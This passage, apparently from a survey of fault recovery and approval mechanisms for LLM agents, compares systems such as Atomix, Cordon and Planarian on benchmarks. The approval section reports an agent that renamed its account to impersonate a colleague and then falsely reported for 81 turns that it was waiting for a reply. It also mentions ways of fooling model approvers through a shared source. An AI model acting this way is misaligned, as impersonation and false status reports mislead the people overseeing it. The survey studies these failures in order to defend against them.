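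The clearest result concerns email. The researchers ran each method 600 times with different rates of injected faults, and each run included two emails. Atomix let none of the 1,200 emails out improperly, while all 1,200 got out when tools acted immediately. Restoring a snapshot after each fault and retrying, without holding back output, let out 1,351, which was worse than not retrying because some emails were sent twice.

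Mohammadi and colleagues also ran 30 tasks from each of three existing benchmarks and made 30% of tool calls fail. The table shows the share of tasks solved.

| Benchmark | Atomix | Snapshot and retry | Compensation without retry | No protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena (websites) | 57.2% | 53.2% | 7.8% | 3.3% |
| OSWorld (desktop programs) | 37.0% | 37.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| τ-bench (customer service) | 53.5% | 41.0% | 7.7% | 0.0% |

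Most of the gain comes from retrying, which the two weak methods never did. Atomix did noticeably better than snapshots only on the customer service tasks, and even there the margins of error overlapped slightly. These tests barely used the frontiers because the agents mostly worked on one thing at a time.

Atomix also leaves the classical problem unsolved. The prototype records the calls it has made only in working memory, so if Atomix itself crashes, it may repeat them. Its rule is based on whether earlier work could still interfere, not on whether the system could recover the decision. An agent that hangs blocks every agent behind it until the coordinating software stops waiting for it.

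### Holding effects until the whole task passes a check

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) holds effects for the length of a task so that a checker can look at them together. In one example, an agent investigating a server failure reads logs that contain a secret access key, summarises them, and prepares a message to colleagues. Reading logs and sending messages are each normal, but together they might reveal the key.

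Cordon runs file changes on a separate copy and holds messages, network requests and other outside effects in an outbox. It also records which result came from which, so it can trace the message back to the logs even if the summary no longer contains the key's exact text. At the end it checks the task as a whole against the user's instructions, the agent's permissions and the company's rules. If the task passes, Cordon applies the file changes and releases the outbox, and otherwise it discards both.

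A crash can interrupt this at any point, and the recovery rules follow the classical logic closely:

| What Cordon had recorded | What recovery does |
|---|---|
| A prepared task with no sign that a command ran | Cancels it |
| A command that may have run partway | Asks a person to review it |
| A task under validation | Validates it again |
| The start of a commit | Finishes the commit if the saved files still match the plan, and otherwise rolls back |
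| An effect still in the outbox | Keeps it there |
| An effect already sent | Doesn't resend it without evidence that the first attempt failed |

Cordon attaches an idempotency key to each outbox entry, which settles the last case if the receiver honours keys. Otherwise, Cordon leaves a person to resolve the uncertainty.

Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 workflows designed to end in a harmful effect, such as a leaked secret or a mass deletion. Without protection, the agent caused the harm in all 45. Imitations of existing defences, such as permission checks on single calls, stopped 14 beforehand and detected five more only afterward, while Cordon stopped all 45. Chen's team designed the workflows, the imitations and the rules that Cordon checks, so the perfect score is mostly evidence that whole-task checking can catch these patterns. They tested rollback on only five failed runs.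 The median rollback took about 4 milliseconds, and all 15 checks on resuming passed.

Tasks ran about a quarter faster with Cordon than without it, not counting time spent waiting for a person's approval. An outbox that releases messages only at the end of a task also doesn't suit an agent that has to ask the customer a question halfway through. The developer would have to split that job into two tasks, with a commit before the question is sent.

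### Undoing remote changes, and refusing outdated ones

*Planarian* (2026) describes a system for agents that need to see the results of their remote changes immediately. It saves the agent's local state between tool calls and records, for each remote change, an action that would offset it. When the agent goes back to an earlier point, Planarian restores the saved state and runs the offsetting actions. It also tells the agent what happened after that point, as AgentRewind does with its notes. In tests on system and database administration, including one in which the agent changed a remote database, Planarian added 1 to 3% to the completion time. This method can reverse a change to a database row but not the sending of an email, which has no offsetting action.

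An effect can also become wrong while it waits. Suppose the agent prepares the 500-euro payment in the morning, and the developer replaces the invoice with a corrected one at noon. The saved request can still be recovered, but it is out of date. In *Authority at Commit Time* (Salas, 2026), agents propose effects but don't carry them out. Each proposal lists what it relied on, including facts, company policy and the versions of the models that produced it. A central service compares the list with the current state. If nothing relevant has changed, it reserves the effect under a key and sends it through an outbox. Otherwise, it rejects the proposal and has the agent redo the affected work.

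Here the system deliberately discards a logged decision that classical recovery would try to reproduce. The two approaches are compatible because the system checks the decision before releasing the payment. Once the payment has been sent, recovery has to preserve the decision that led to it, even if that decision is outdated.

In a small evaluation of the mechanism, 18 authorised commands produced exactly 18 outside effects when every effect had to pass through the service. The service can check only what a proposal lists, so an agent that read the invoice but didn't list it would still pay the old amount.

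### Approval as a release gate

A payment can follow the output commit rule and still be wrong, as when P paid the wrong seller. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed the account it was logged in with to "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and reported for another 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Nothing had crashed, and restoring the agent would not have changed the account's name back.

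The same study examined 95 failed runs of groups of agents. In 56 of them, the error was in a plan or policy that a restore would have repeated. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in most of those no agent acted on it. A language model classified the runs, so the exact shares are uncertain, but they suggest that a check just before release could often have found evidence of the error.

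A person's approval is one such check. It delays the effect by minutes or days, far longer than any log write, so it makes sense mainly for effects that nobody can repeat safely or offset. In classical rollback-recovery terms, an approval is an input from the outside world, so the system should save it before acting on it.

But an approval is also used up when the agent acts on it. Suppose the manager approves the payment, the agent pays, and the framework then restores a checkpoint from just before the payment. The restored agent holds an approval that looks unused. If it pays again, the company has made two payments when the manager agreed to only one. Recovery should restore the old value of most inputs, but restoring a used approval is a fault.

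The service that accepts approvals therefore has to keep the record of which ones the agent has used, outside the agent's recovery boundary. In *ACRFence*'s tests, a simulated approval service that checked only whether an approval was genuine accepted a used one in both of two attempts, but it refused every time when it kept a list of used approvals. That list must not roll back either. *ACRFence* cites a bug report for HashiCorp Vault, a program that stores passwords and access keys, in which a single-use token reappeared in the database after a restore from a snapshot, and nobody could revoke it.

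The approval also has to match what the agent sends. If the manager approved an email saying that version 2.1 contains the fix, and the restored model writes 2.2 instead, the approval doesn't cover the new text. Cordon ties each approval to one task, one action, one destination and a limited time. The time limit matters even without a restore, since an approval from Monday may be based on an invoice that the developer withdrew on Thursday. Ding and colleagues point out that stored permissions can similarly grant access long after the user meant them to lapse.

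Pausing for approval can cause an agent to repeat actions. When a LangGraph workflow resumes after a person answers, it runs the interrupted unit again from the beginning, so an email sent earlier in that unit goes out twice. According to *ACRFence*, a LangGraph maintainer has confirmed that steps before the pause run again and that the design makes this hard to fix. Developers can avoid the repeat by putting actions with outside effects after the pause or in a separate unit.

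People are also imperfect checkers. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites an experiment in which 36 participants supervised a coding agent. They ran general checks instead of looking for evidence about the particular change, so they missed defects that caused no visible error, yet felt confident. Reviewers also have limited attention. If an agent produced 200 outside effects a day and each took two minutes to review, a reviewer would need almost seven hours.

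Some companies may let other models approve routine payments. Several approvals give less protection than their number suggests if all the models read the same document. In one study that *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites, every reliable way of fooling such approvers relied on a source they shared. At the same level of safety, a rule that counted independent sources blocked 0.9% of correct payments, while the best rule that counted votes blocked 7.4%.
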